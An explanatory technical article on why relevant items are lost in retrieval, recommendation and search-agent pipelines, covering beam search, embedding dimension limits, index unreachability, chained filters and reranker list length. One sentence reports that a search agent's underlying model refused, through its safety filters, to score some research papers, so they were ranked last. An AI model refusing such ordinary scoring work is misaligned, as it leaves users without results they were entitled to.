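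Zou and colleagues also ran a live test on an e-commerce advertising platform from July 1 to July 12, 2026, with 15% of traffic in each group. Compared with a TIGER-style system, ReSID increased tail items' share of exposure by 4.0%, advertising revenue by 1.3%, the click-through rate by 1.1% and the value of goods sold by 0.8%. None of these figures measures whether buyers ended up with better products. The test replaced the whole retrieval method, so it doesn't show which part produced the gains. The company has used ReSID for its main traffic since July, so this is a developer's report on its own product, though they have released the code and model checkpoints.

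### Making the beam more varied

Even the outputs that survive may offer little choice. Most of them tend to descend from one strong prefix and differ only in their last few words. Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, divide the beam into groups that take turns at each step. The first group searches normally. Each later group subtracts a penalty from a token's score for every time an earlier group has just used that token:

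adjusted score = log-probability − λ × (number of earlier uses at this step)

On a standard set of photographs, this more than doubled the number of distinct four-word sequences in the captions. Human judges preferred the diverse captions for about 50% of simple images, which is no better than chance, but for 84% of complex ones.

A varied beam can still miss the best option. In the supplier example, three groups of one reach C only if λ exceeds 0.92, the difference between the log-probabilities of A and C. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that values from 0.2 to 0.8 worked well for most tasks. At those values, the third group returns to A or B, whereas ordinary beam search with a width of 3 would keep C.

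Beam search also does poorly on code. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model eight attempts at each programming problem. At least one attempt succeeded on 32.9% of problems with beam search, 33.5% with diverse beam search and 48.2% with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

Stochastic beam search, described in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019), adds random noise to the log-probabilities and keeps the highest totals. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the result is an exact random sample from the model without duplicates. The method carries the noise over from each prefix to its continuations, so an unlikely prefix that was lucky at the first step keeps its advantage. With fresh noise at every step, it would need to be lucky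 again and again.

This makes every complete output reachable unless another rule has cut its tokens. With two draws, the C firm would appear about 35% of the time if the other firms' probabilities were small and evenly spread. In tests, stochastic beam search produced better translations than diverse beam search at the same level of variety.

### Why a wider beam is no simple cure

Widening the beam to 3 solves the supplier example, but research on machine translation gave an early warning against this approach. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*) wrote a program that always finds the model's most probable translation, because it abandons a partial output only once its score falls below that of a complete one. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

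For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Each extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so longer translations tend to have lower probabilities. If a model gave each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation would have a probability of 0.0008, less than an empty translation at 0.001. A narrow beam deletes the empty translation at the first step, just as it deleted C. Beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time, and its translations were better as a result. They scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100, while those from exact search scored 2.1. Widening the beam to 100 took ten times as long and still missed the most probable translation 53.6% of the time.

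Product codes usually have a fixed length, so a recommender can't return an empty answer. But a wider search also gives a poor scorer more chances to be wrong. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studied beam search over whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. If the scores contain random errors of typical size σ, the largest boost that error gives to any of n − 1 wrong candidates is about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), which grows with n. When the scores came from Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. With scores from a model trained to judge reasoning steps, the same change raised accuracy by 6.2 points.

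In recommenders, much of the loss has causes other than the search. In *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items*, Yao and Zhu (2026) scored every product in the catalogue to find the model's true top ten, then measured how many of those ten survived the search. For sports products with a beam width of 50, 88.4% survived. In all six of their settings, every loss from the top ten happened at the first token, so they widened the first step to 100 and narrowed the later ones, keeping the total search budget the same. With this change, 99.3% survived.

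That almost completely fixed the search, but the number of users whose actual next purchase appeared in the top ten rose only from 659 to 677, out of 35,598. Nearly all the other purchases ranked below tenth in the model's scores. The search misses more of a longer list. For sports products, a uniform width of 100 recovered about 99% of the model's top ten but only 86% of its top 100.

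## Why are some relevant documents and products never retrieved?

Beam search removes an option while the model is still generating it. Castell, the supplier that the retriever ranked 900th, was eliminated earlier, before any language model had read its profile.

Most embedding retrievers use two encoders. One computes the documents' vectors in advance, and the other computes the request's vector when it arrives. The retriever then scores each document by similarity, usually with the inner product:

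s(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … 

The retriever sorts the documents by score and returns the first k. Recall at k is the share of the relevant documents that appear among those k. Castell's profile could match the request quite well and still not be returned if 200 other profiles score higher.

BM25, the standard keyword search method, adds up a score for each word of the request that occurs in the document. *T-Retrievability* (Chang, Meng and Ganguly, 2025) explains that the score depends on the word's importance within the document, how informative the word is, and the document's length. A profile that shares no words with the request scores zero, so BM25 can't connect "valve bodies" with "flow-control components". An embedding retriever might, but it compresses a text of any length into a vector of fixed size, and *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* warns that this can lose identifiers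 and rare terms. A hybrid system runs both searches and merges the lists, so one search can find a supplier that the other misses.

### Short, early and literal

A supplier's place in the ranking depends partly on how somebody wrote its profile. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this with pairs of documents that differed in one respect. ("Dense retriever" is another name for an embedding retriever.) They used 250 factual questions for each test, such as where a particular politician was born. The retrievers tended to give a document a higher score if:

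- the sentence with the answer came at the beginning;
- that sentence stood alone, without further text after it;
- the document used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" in both;
- the document repeated the name.

The preference for matching names was very consistent. The t-statistic, which compares the average difference in scores with its margin of error, was 14.4 for one version of the retriever Contriever and 16.6 for another, Dragon+. Any value above 1.97 was statistically significant. But these figures don't show how many places a document would lose in a real ranking.

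Fayyaz and colleagues then tested several biases together, using pairs of documents. One document in each pair repeated the name twice and added a sentence about the subject that did not answer the question. The other contained the answer, with four unrelated sentences before it and four after. Contriever scored the document with the answer higher in one pair out of 250. ReasonIR-8B, the best of the eight retrievers, did so in 20. The test was deliberately hard, so real searches should fail far less often. But a supplier profile that opens with the founding family's history and mentions valve bodies in the fifth paragraph has some of the same disadvantages.

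A language model can't easily make up for a relevant document that wasn't retrieved. GPT-4o answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when it had the document with the answer. When it had the document that the retrievers ranked higher instead, it did slightly worse than with no document at all.

### How many different shortlists can the vectors produce?

Some losses would remain even if every profile were well written. Suppose Castell's vector is exactly the average of three other suppliers' vectors. Its inner product with any request is then the average of their three scores, so one of them always scores at least as high as Castell. Castell can never come first on its own for any request. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* calls such items hidden documents. Nearly all leading text retrievers avoid this particular problem by scaling every vector to length one. Castell then comes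 first for a request whose vector points in exactly the same direction as its own.

But a buyer usually wants several suppliers, and some combinations may be impossible even if each supplier can come first alone. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied how many combinations a set of vectors can produce. Take n documents, each with a vector of d numbers and length one. For any set S of k documents, there should be a request vector u_S that scores every document in S at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number γ is the margin, which leaves room for noise and rounding. If this is to work for every possible set of k documents, then

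d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof is about packing spheres. Take two different sets, S and T, with a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The request u_S scores i at least 2γ above j, and u_T scores j at least 2γ above i. Adding the two inequalities gives

(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ

where v_i and v_j are the documents' vectors. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the request vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of them. Every one of the C(n, k) sets needs its own ball, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

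For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, embeddings need at least 12 dimensions for sets of two documents, 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. According to Weller and colleagues, most embeddings for web-scale search have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096.

Weller and colleagues also ran an experiment without any language. An optimiser could move the request and document vectors freely to try to make every pair of documents the top two for some request. They added documents until it failed, then fitted a curve to the failure points. From the curve, they predicted that 512 dimensions would be enough for about 500,000 documents, 1,024 for 4 million and 4,096 for 250 million. But the collections they tested were tiny, with a hundred documents already needing more than 18 dimensions, so the predictions extend the curve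 a very long way.

### A simple test that retrievers fail

To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents about what invented people like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?" Each question has two correct documents, both from the same group of 46, and nearly every pair in that group answers some question.

*Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the share of correct documents that reached the top 100:

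| Retriever | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Embeddings | about 10% |
| GritLM | 16% |
| Promptriever | 19% |
| ModernColBERT | 65% |
| BM25 | nearly 90% |

The first three use one vector per document. ModernColBERT, a multi-vector retriever, keeps a small vector for every token, so it can match individual words in the question to individual words in the document. BM25 did best because the questions and documents used the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms in a smaller version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the embedding model Qwen3's fell by 38.9%.

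The smaller version contained only the 46 relevant documents, and even there the best embedding model ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once, answered every question correctly. A good final judge could therefore have answered the questions if the retriever had given it the right documents.

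However, the free optimiser needed only 12 dimensions for those 46 documents, while the embedding models had between 1,024 and 4,096. A shortage of dimensions therefore can't explain why the models failed the smaller test. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the result suggests other weaknesses.

### What later work changed

Part of the table of minimum dimensions describes an impossible task. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, calculated the largest gap in scores that vectors could provide for every set of k documents, given unlimited dimensions. In a large collection, it is about 1/√k. For sets of 100, that is 0.1, but a margin of 0.1 requires a gap of 0.2. The figure of 425 is therefore a correct minimum but a misleading target, since no number of dimensions would be enough. For sets of ten, the largest possible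 gap is about 0.32, so that requirement can be met.

If a tiny margin is acceptable, very few dimensions are needed. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to retrieve any set of k documents, however large the collection, so five would cover every pair. But for pairs from a million documents, a formula in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) guarantees a margin of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, far below the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic.

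The same result shows that suitable vectors existed in five dimensions for every collection size in the optimiser experiment, so the optimiser failed to find them. Bangachev and colleagues found that a different training objective succeeded with far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE, the objective Weller and colleagues used for their main results.

Bangachev and colleagues also showed that getting close to the best possible margin requires a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k log(n/k). That number grows slowly with the size of the collection. For sets of ten, going from a million documents to a billion raises it by about 60%. This helps explain why embeddings with about 1,000 dimensions can work for enormous collections.

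Real users also don't ask for every possible set. QUEST, a test collection with 325,000 documents, has 3,357 queries, while the number of possible sets of 20 documents is about 7 × 10⁹¹. Weller and colleagues point out that test collections contain only a small sample of what people might ask, and that requests with several conditions can bring together documents that previously had nothing in common. For example, the pump manufacturer might want firms that machine valve bodies, hold a certain certificate and deliver within three weeks. But the theorem is about retrievers that must return exactly the right set. The manufacturer's retriever passes on 200 suppliers, so it can include many wrong ones as long as it includes the few good ones. Weller and colleagues say they have no theoretical result for retrieval that allows some mistakes and can't predict which types of combinations will fail.

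Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested where the losses occur in practice. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to search for the best vector for each request. On nearly all of the 20 datasets, these vectors could retrieve at least 95% of the relevant documents. The request vectors that encoders produced rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%. For each request, these figures count only as many top results as there are relevant documents, but the encoders' recall stayed below that of the best vectors even with 100 results.

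Extra training helped only with requests the encoders had already seen. On a set of difficult questions called BRIGHT, a large Qwen3 encoder reached a recall of 0.98 on its training questions but only 0.25 on new ones. On LIMIT, it learned the training questions perfectly but scored 0.07 on new ones, while a multi-vector retriever scored 0.998. Wikum and colleagues caution that better training might narrow the gap.

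So for most requests in these tests, some vector would have retrieved the missing documents, but the encoder did not produce it. Rewording a request might therefore help a buyer, since different words produce a different vector, but nobody has shown that ordinary rewording would produce the best vector.

Theoretical limits still matter for some tasks. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of retrieval tasks for which single vectors would need to be exponentially large, while multi-vector embeddings could stay much smaller. On their benchmark, ANDOR, single-vector models did poorly and improved only marginally with training. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) proves that vectors with too small a fraction of the necessary dimensions can do no better than a coin toss on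 comparisons such as "A is more similar to B than to C".

Developers therefore have good reason to worry about requests that combine conditions, but a million documents and 768 dimensions alone don't indicate a problem. A more useful warning sign, quoted in VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search*, is that a system consistently returns only one of several documents the user needs. The article also reports that Weller and colleagues recommend hybrid search.

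### Counting how often each document appears

Recall requires somebody to know which documents are relevant. Retrievability needs only a large set of requests, Q. It is the share of those requests for which a document D appears in the first k results:

r(D) = (number of requests in Q that rank D in the first k) / |Q|

A document with a retrievability of zero never appeared. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, then summarises how unequal the n documents are:

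G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2n² r̄)

Here r̄ is the average retrievability. G is zero if all documents appear equally often and close to one if a single document in a large collection is the only one that ever appears. If five suppliers appear in 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 out of ten searches, G is 0.6.

Chang and colleagues compared how evenly retrievers spread attention across 8.8 million passages, using about 101,000 real Bing queries and giving more weight to higher places within the top 100. The Gini coefficient, which is higher when attention is less even, was 0.47 for BM25 (keyword search), 0.40 for an embedding retriever called TCT-ColBERT and 0.39 for SPLADE, which learns weights for words. In this test, the embedding retriever spread attention more evenly than keyword search. BM25 also ranked relevant passages much less accurately than the other two.

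Some inequality is reasonable, since a supplier that makes fifty kinds of valve should appear more often than one that makes a single kind. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues divided the queries into 5,000 topics and calculated the coefficient within each. The average was 0.29 for BM25, 0.30 for TCT-ColBERT and 0.31 for SPLADE, so BM25 was now the most even, by a small margin. In its worst topic, though, BM25 reached 0.74, compared with 0.54 for TCT-ColBERT.

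### Argus and the blind spots

*With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) looks for things that embedding retrievers regularly miss. The researchers started from Wikidata, a public database that records links between people, places, works and other entities. For each target entity, they collected the entities linked to it and used the first paragraph of each one's Wikipedia article as a request. If the target was a church, for example, one request might be the first paragraph of the article on Romanesque architecture.

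The retriever then ranked the target in a pool of 800 candidates. The others were neutral, meaning that Wikidata did not link them directly to the request. A hit meant a place in the top 50. The Retrieval Probability Score, or RPS, is the share of requests that produced a hit:

RPS₅₀(x) = (1 / |T_x|) × Σ Hit₅₀(x, t), summed over each t in T_x

Random ranking would score about 0.06 (50/800). Contriever averaged about 0.11, so it missed the target for nearly 90% of the linked requests, even though none of the competitors had a direct link.

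A link in Wikidata is a loose standard of relevance. Somebody who wants to read about Romanesque architecture may not want an article about one particular church. Taghavi and colleagues also took each vector from the part of the text that mentions the entity's name, which may not match how a live system represents the whole document. The score shows that Contriever detects few of these connections, but not that ordinary searches miss 90% of useful documents.

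Taghavi and colleagues could partly predict an entity's RPS from its embedding alone. They trained a small model for each of eight retrievers, and the models' estimates correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78. When the models sorted entities into low, middle and high scores, they were right 66% to 80% of the time. Those percentages overstate how well the models did for retrievers with mostly low scores. For Contriever, overall accuracy was 80%, but the average across the three groups was only 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

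*From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) also reports, in a study of 27 embedding models and 11 datasets, that the arrangement of the vectors around a document can predict how retrievable it is.

Argus, the system in the Taghavi study, uses its predictions to repair the index. It finds the names in each document, flags those with a predicted RPS below 0.3, and looks up two Wikipedia paragraphs for each flagged name. It then adds copies of the document with this text to the index, alongside the original. For a supplier with a two-line profile, the equivalent would be a second version of the profile that explains what its products are for.

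On three sets of difficult retrieval tasks, this raised the eight retrievers' average ranking score (nDCG, here on a scale of 0 to 100) by 3.4, 6.8 and 1.7 points. These are useful gains because the starting scores were low, mostly between 5 and 35. With the BGE-M3 retriever, replacing each original document with one expanded version still raised the average for three subjects in BRIGHT from 10.4 to 13.5, so the gains do not come only from giving each document more entries in the index.

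There is less evidence that the predictions matter. With BGE-M3, adding text for the flagged names raised the BRIGHT score to 13.9, while adding it for every name gave 12.6 in one comparison and 13.3 in another. But across all of BRIGHT, Argus flagged 95% of the names for that retriever, so it is hard to see why leaving out the other 5% would help so much. There is stronger evidence that relevant background text helps, since unrelated paragraphs raised the score only to 10.9.

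### Losses inside the index

Comparing the request with every vector can take too long when there are millions of products, so many systems use an approximate nearest-neighbour index, which examines only a small part of the collection. The search can therefore miss some of the closest matches.

A common type is HNSW, short for hierarchical navigable small world. It stores the vectors as points in a graph, with links between nearby points and several layers, of which the upper ones contain fewer points. A search works roughly like this:

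1. Start at a fixed entry point in the top layer.
2. Move to whichever linked point is closest to the request, and repeat until no link leads closer.
3. Go down a layer and continue from there.
4. In the bottom layer, explore more widely, keeping a limited list of the best points found so far.
5. Return the k closest points on that list.

The search can stop before it reaches a good match. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026) notes that the results may omit true neighbours or contain fewer than k items. A longer list in step 4 makes these omissions less likely but slows the search.

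A longer list can't help if no link leads to the document. HNSW limits the number of links from each point, and *Dynamic Graph Indexing for Label-Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) describes how it chooses them. The program considers a point's possible neighbours from nearest to farthest and skips any that are closer to an already chosen neighbour than to the point itself, because the search can probably reach them through that neighbour. Links are one-way, so when a point's list of links grows too long and the program shortens it, a point removed from it may lose one of the few links that lead to it.

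*Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (2024) defines an unreachable point as one that has outgoing links but no incoming links in any layer. No search can return such a point, even if it matches the request perfectly, unless it is the entry point. Unreachable points are extremely rare in a newly built index. They appear when HNSW's update procedure replaces old points with new ones without restoring all the incoming links. The paper demonstrates this on a standard dataset, SIFT, by repeatedly deleting 5% of the points and inserting them again. A marketplace that replaces listings every day updates its index in a similar way.

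Other indexes have had the same fault. *Fast Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with a Dynamic Exploration Graph* (2023) reports points without incoming links in three types of graph index. The worst measured case, in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High Dimensional Data* (2016), is slightly different. An index called KGraph had split into many disconnected parts on one dataset, and 60.38% of its points had no path to any of the true nearest neighbours. A search that started at one of those points was bound to fail. On a second dataset, the figure was 0.04%. HNSW had no such points on either dataset, but the test did not involve repeated updates.

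The pump manufacturer does not need to accept this risk. With 10,000 suppliers and 768 numbers per vector, an exact comparison takes fewer than eight million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. The exact comparison would find every supplier that an index had made unreachable, although Castell would still rank 900th.

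## What happens when several filters run in a row?

A supplier that gets past the retriever still has to get past the reranker and the language model. Its chance of appearing in the answer is the product of three pass rates:

P(in answer) = P(retrieved) × P(in top 20 | retrieved) × P(named | in top 20)

The vertical bar means "given that". Consider all the requests for which a well-known firm and a little-known firm would be equally good choices, and suppose they pass at these invented rates:

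| Firm | Retriever | Reranker | Language model | In the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 88% |
| Little-known | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 12% |

The well-known firm passes each stage at most 2.4 times as often as the little-known one, but it reaches the answer more than seven times as often. Repairing one stage has a limited effect. If the language model named the little-known firm 95% of the time, the firm would still appear in only 29% of the answers.

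Developers who check one stage at a time can easily miss this. Suppose half of the suitable firms are well-known and half are little-known. The retriever passes 79% of the suitable firms, the reranker passes 78% of those it receives, and the language model names 82% of those it receives. The language model drops the largest proportion of the little-known firms it receives, but it still has the highest overall pass rate because few of those firms reach it. Little-known firms' share of the remaining suitable firms falls from 50% to 38%, then 24%, then 12%.

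Multiplying the pass rates gives the exact overall rate because each rate after the first counts only the firms that passed the previous stage. If a developer instead tests every stage on all the requests, multiplying the results is correct only when the stages fail independently. Stages trained on the same clicks or text tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose the three stages, tested separately, pass the little-known firm on 60%, 50% and 40% of requests. The firm would appear in 12% of the answers if the failures were independent, and in 40% if they overlapped as much as possible.

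Shared training data can make a chain of filters lose fewer options than multiplying their pass rates would predict, but the filters repeatedly drop the same ones. It also makes a backup less useful. Two retrievers that each miss a firm on 40% of requests will both miss it on 16% if they fail independently, and on 40% if they always fail on the same requests.

### Learning from its own shortlists

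So far the pass rates have been fixed, but in a recommender that learns from clicks and purchases, they depend on what the system showed before. A product that scores low doesn't appear, so nobody clicks on it, and the next model learns from records that show no clicks on that product.

This loop can start by chance. Imagine that every new supplier satisfies 80% of its buyers, and that the system stops recommending any supplier whose satisfaction rate falls below 50%. A fifth of these suppliers will disappoint their first buyer, drop to 0% and never appear again. A supplier with a lucky start keeps getting orders, which bring its rating down towards 80%, but a dropped supplier gets no more orders that could raise its rating.

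The usual remedy is exploration, which means sometimes recommending an item because the system knows little about it. A standard method, LinUCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each item's estimated value and picks the highest total. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems*, showed that this can fail when two stages explore separately. Their example has three items, worth 0.50, 0.25 and 0.75 on average. One nominator can propose only the first item, and another chooses between the other two. The ranker has been in service for longer and already knows all three values. Then:

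1. The second nominator knows little about the 0.25 item, so it adds a large bonus and proposes that item.
2. The ranker knows the item is poor and recommends the 0.50 item instead.
3. The nominator gets no feedback on the 0.25 item, so the bonus stays large and it proposes the same item again.

The 0.75 item seldom reaches the ranker. Hron and colleagues call this a deadlock. The nominator reasonably explores and the ranker reasonably rejects a poor item, but together they keep recommending the second-best item. In 400 simulated runs, giving the ranker more training beforehand made the system perform worse.

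Hron and colleagues' solution is to pass information from the ranker back to the nominator. Whenever the nominator's estimate for its proposal is less certain than the ranker's, the nominator uses the ranker's estimate and level of certainty instead. The nominator then learns from rejections, and a better-trained ranker improves the system. The change takes three lines of code. The test was tiny, and they concede that the extreme case may be rare in practice, although a milder form appeared when the ranker was only partly trained.

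### Good stages that work badly together

Two stages together can also do better than either stage's performance alone would suggest. In their 2021 experiments, Hron and colleagues gave the nominators only some of the information about each item and gave the ranker all of it. The combined system clearly outperformed a single-stage system with the nominators' limited information, because the ranker could correct some of the nominators' mistakes.

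They also proved that a ranker can train as if it were the only stage. If a guarantee on its losses holds for any sequence of candidates, it still holds when nominators choose the candidates. The same is not true of nominators. In one example, the first nominator always proposes item A, and the second chooses between B and C. The second nominator fits a linear formula to two of the three features that determine an item's value.

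| Item | Visible features | True value | Prediction after training on all items | Prediction after training on B and C only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, −1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | not needed |
| B | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.00 |

In the two visible features, A looks like the exact opposite of C, so A's positive value counts as evidence against C. After training on everything, the nominator proposes B. A perfect ranker can then choose only between A and B, so it gets 0.50, less than the 0.58 average from picking randomly among all three.

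Training each nominator only on its own items fixes the problem in this example. But Hron and colleagues constructed another example in which the same approach makes a nominator propose the worst of its three items, while training on all items makes it propose the best. More data doesn't help in either case, because the formula can't represent the effect of the missing feature.

They therefore used a method called a mixture of experts, which gives each nominator's prediction a weight and trains the weights and the nominators together, so that the system learns which nominator should handle which items. On Amazon data with 100 items, this method found more of the right items in the top five than dividing the items among nominators at random did in most settings, though not always with the smallest training sets. The test used stored data, so it doesn't show what would happen once the system's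 own recommendations started to shape its training data.

### Would a longer list solve the problem?

Castell, in 900th place, would reach the reranker if the retriever passed on 900 suppliers instead of 200. But the reranker would then have more suppliers to sort. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested rerankers on thousands of documents. It ran 87 experiments, combining three retrievers with up to four rerankers on eight datasets, and measured how many relevant documents ended up in the top ten.

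Reranking helped at some list length in 85% of the experiments on academic data and 89% of those on company data. The longest list rarely gave the best result:

| Outcome | Academic data | Company data |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking helped, and the longest list was best | 3.3% | 14.8% |
| Reranking helped at some length, but the longest list was worse than no reranking | 53.3% | 44.4% |

Some of the errors were bizarre. For a query about Gabonese children with a rare syndrome, one reranker ranked a text about a combined sink and dishwasher fourth, though the retriever had ranked it 4,616th. Jacob and colleagues call such results phantom hits. Every extra document gives the reranker another chance to make this mistake, much as a wider beam gives a poor scorer more chances to be wrong.

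Jacob and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in training, though they did not test this. Rerankers take a lot of computation to train, so developers use few irrelevant documents and often take those from a retriever's results. In one family of models, the embedding model was trained against 16,384 random irrelevant documents at a time and the reranker against only four. A reranker trained mostly on near misses may score completely unrelated documents badly. If they are right, this is the training loop again, with one stage trained only on what another stage let through.

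The rerankers in those experiments scored each document separately, although the researchers could not confirm the design of two that were closed products. Jacob and colleagues also tried a language model, GPT-4o mini, which compared 20 documents at a time, working up from the bottom of the list. Its results kept improving up to 1,000 documents, the most they tried, but it was slow and they tested it with only one retriever.

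Newer work supports the distinction, with some qualifications. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped their projects or could have done so. Language models then reranked a retriever's results for the original research questions. The table shows the share of useful papers that reached the top five for 50 broad questions:

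| Candidates | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, retriever's list | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, missing papers added | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1, retriever's list | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1, missing papers added | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

In the rows with missing papers added, every list contains all the useful papers, so only selection can fail. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell from 0.60 to 0.47 as these lists grew. With the retriever's real lists, its score rose, because the gain in coverage more than offset the worse selection. For GPT-4.1, an older model, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Some of the fall may come from the procedure, because lists of more than 20 went through a knockout tournament in which only four papers from each batch of 20 advanced. With 50 questions, the smaller differences could also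 be due to chance.

In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) had a language model rerank 10, 20 or 50 documents and pass the best five to a search agent. This consistently improved both the retrieved documents and the final answers. However, *BRIGHT+* (2025) reports that a small reranker, MiniLM, did worse with 100 candidates than with ten. According to *ListConRanker* (2025), a reranker that compares whole lists can also lose accuracy when it trains on about 20 passages and then receives about 1,000. Singh and a co-author (2026), in *Beyond the Reranker*, found no reliable gain from several common ways of expanding the candidate pool once a strong reranker was in place.

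The right length also depends on the request. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, reranked up to 1,000 results for each of 1,000 Bing queries and found the shortest list that gave each query its best top ten. Some queries kept improving with longer lists, some levelled off early and others got worse. With BM25 as the retriever, using the ideal length for every query would have improved the results by more than 7% while reranking a fifth as many documents. With SPLADE, a stronger retriever, the ideal length averaged only about 20. The 7% is an upper limit because it requires knowing the best length for each query in advance. The team's predictor matched the quality of reranking everything while reranking only about 331 documents per query, but it needs a language model to judge the first ten results beforehand.

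For the pump manufacturer, these results favour a longer list if a strong language model does the reranking and has ample time to run. Passing 900 suppliers to a conventional reranker might bring in Castell and push a better-placed supplier out of the top 20.

### Losses in a search agent

Many AI assistants now search repeatedly. The assistant writes a query, reads the results, opens some of the pages and decides whether to search again. A supplier can be lost because no query described it, it ranked too low in the results, the assistant didn't open its page, the useful passage was cut, or the assistant left it out of the answer.

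Kim and colleagues measured several of these losses for an agent built on GPT-4.1, which they chose because its training ended before any of the projects were published. For every 100 useful papers:

- about 70 were in the retriever's first 100 results for the original question;
- about 46 appeared in at least one of the agent's searches;
- about 40 made the agent's final top 20.

The product is roughly 0.70 × 0.66 × 0.87 = 0.40. The last figure comes from the finding that the agent's top 20 held 57% of the useful papers in the retriever's first 100 and almost none of the others. The agent's repeated searching did slightly worse than a single search with the same retriever. Its top 20 contained 37% of the useful papers for broad questions and 43% for narrower ones, while the single search found 38% and 46%.

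Query wording explains part of this. The first search, which used the question as written, produced about two-thirds of the useful papers that the agents saw. Later queries often drifted from the question. For a question about how AI agents could use past experience, the retriever's first 30 results included three of the four useful papers. The agent went on to search for general work on transfer learning and never saw any of them. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 wrote imaginary abstracts of useful papers and used those as queries, which cut the share of useful papers found in the top 20 results from about 40% to about 20%.

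A stronger agent finds more useful papers but also leaves more of them out of its top results. On two sets of 23 broad questions, the GPT-4.1 agent found 33% and 42% of the useful papers and ranked 32% and 39% in its top 20. The agent built on Claude Fable 5.1 found 64% and 63% but ranked 42% and 47% in its top 20. Some of its losses were unrelated to merit, because the agent ranked a paper below all the scored ones when the model's safety filters blocked a request to score it.

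The best figures for pages and passages come from Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. They ran six agents on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had marked the documents sufficient to answer each question. Every search returned five results, each with an extract of up to 512 tokens.

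The agents' median number of searches ranged from 14 to 33, but their median number of pages opened was only one to three. In a typical run, GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent, received up to 70 results and opened two. It could still read some supplier profiles in full without opening them, because the 512 tokens shown for each result can hold a whole profile. But if a long page mentions the required certificate near the end, the agent will probably never read that part.

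The agents found between 52% and 79% of the key documents and answered between 38% and 74% of the questions correctly. Agents that found more also answered more accurately, with a correlation of 0.99, though across only six agents. Extra searches did not make up for missed documents. The least accurate agent had the highest median number of searches, and GLM 5.1 had the lowest. Useful documents usually turned up early or not at all, and agents that eventually failed kept searching long afterwards.

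Five of the six agents never found a key document in 52% to 64% of their failures. In the rest, they found at least one but still gave a wrong answer or none. The exception, Kimi K2.6, had found a key document in about three-quarters of the cases where it gave a wrong answer. Better retrieval would do little to prevent many of those errors, though some questions required several documents and the agent may have found only one.

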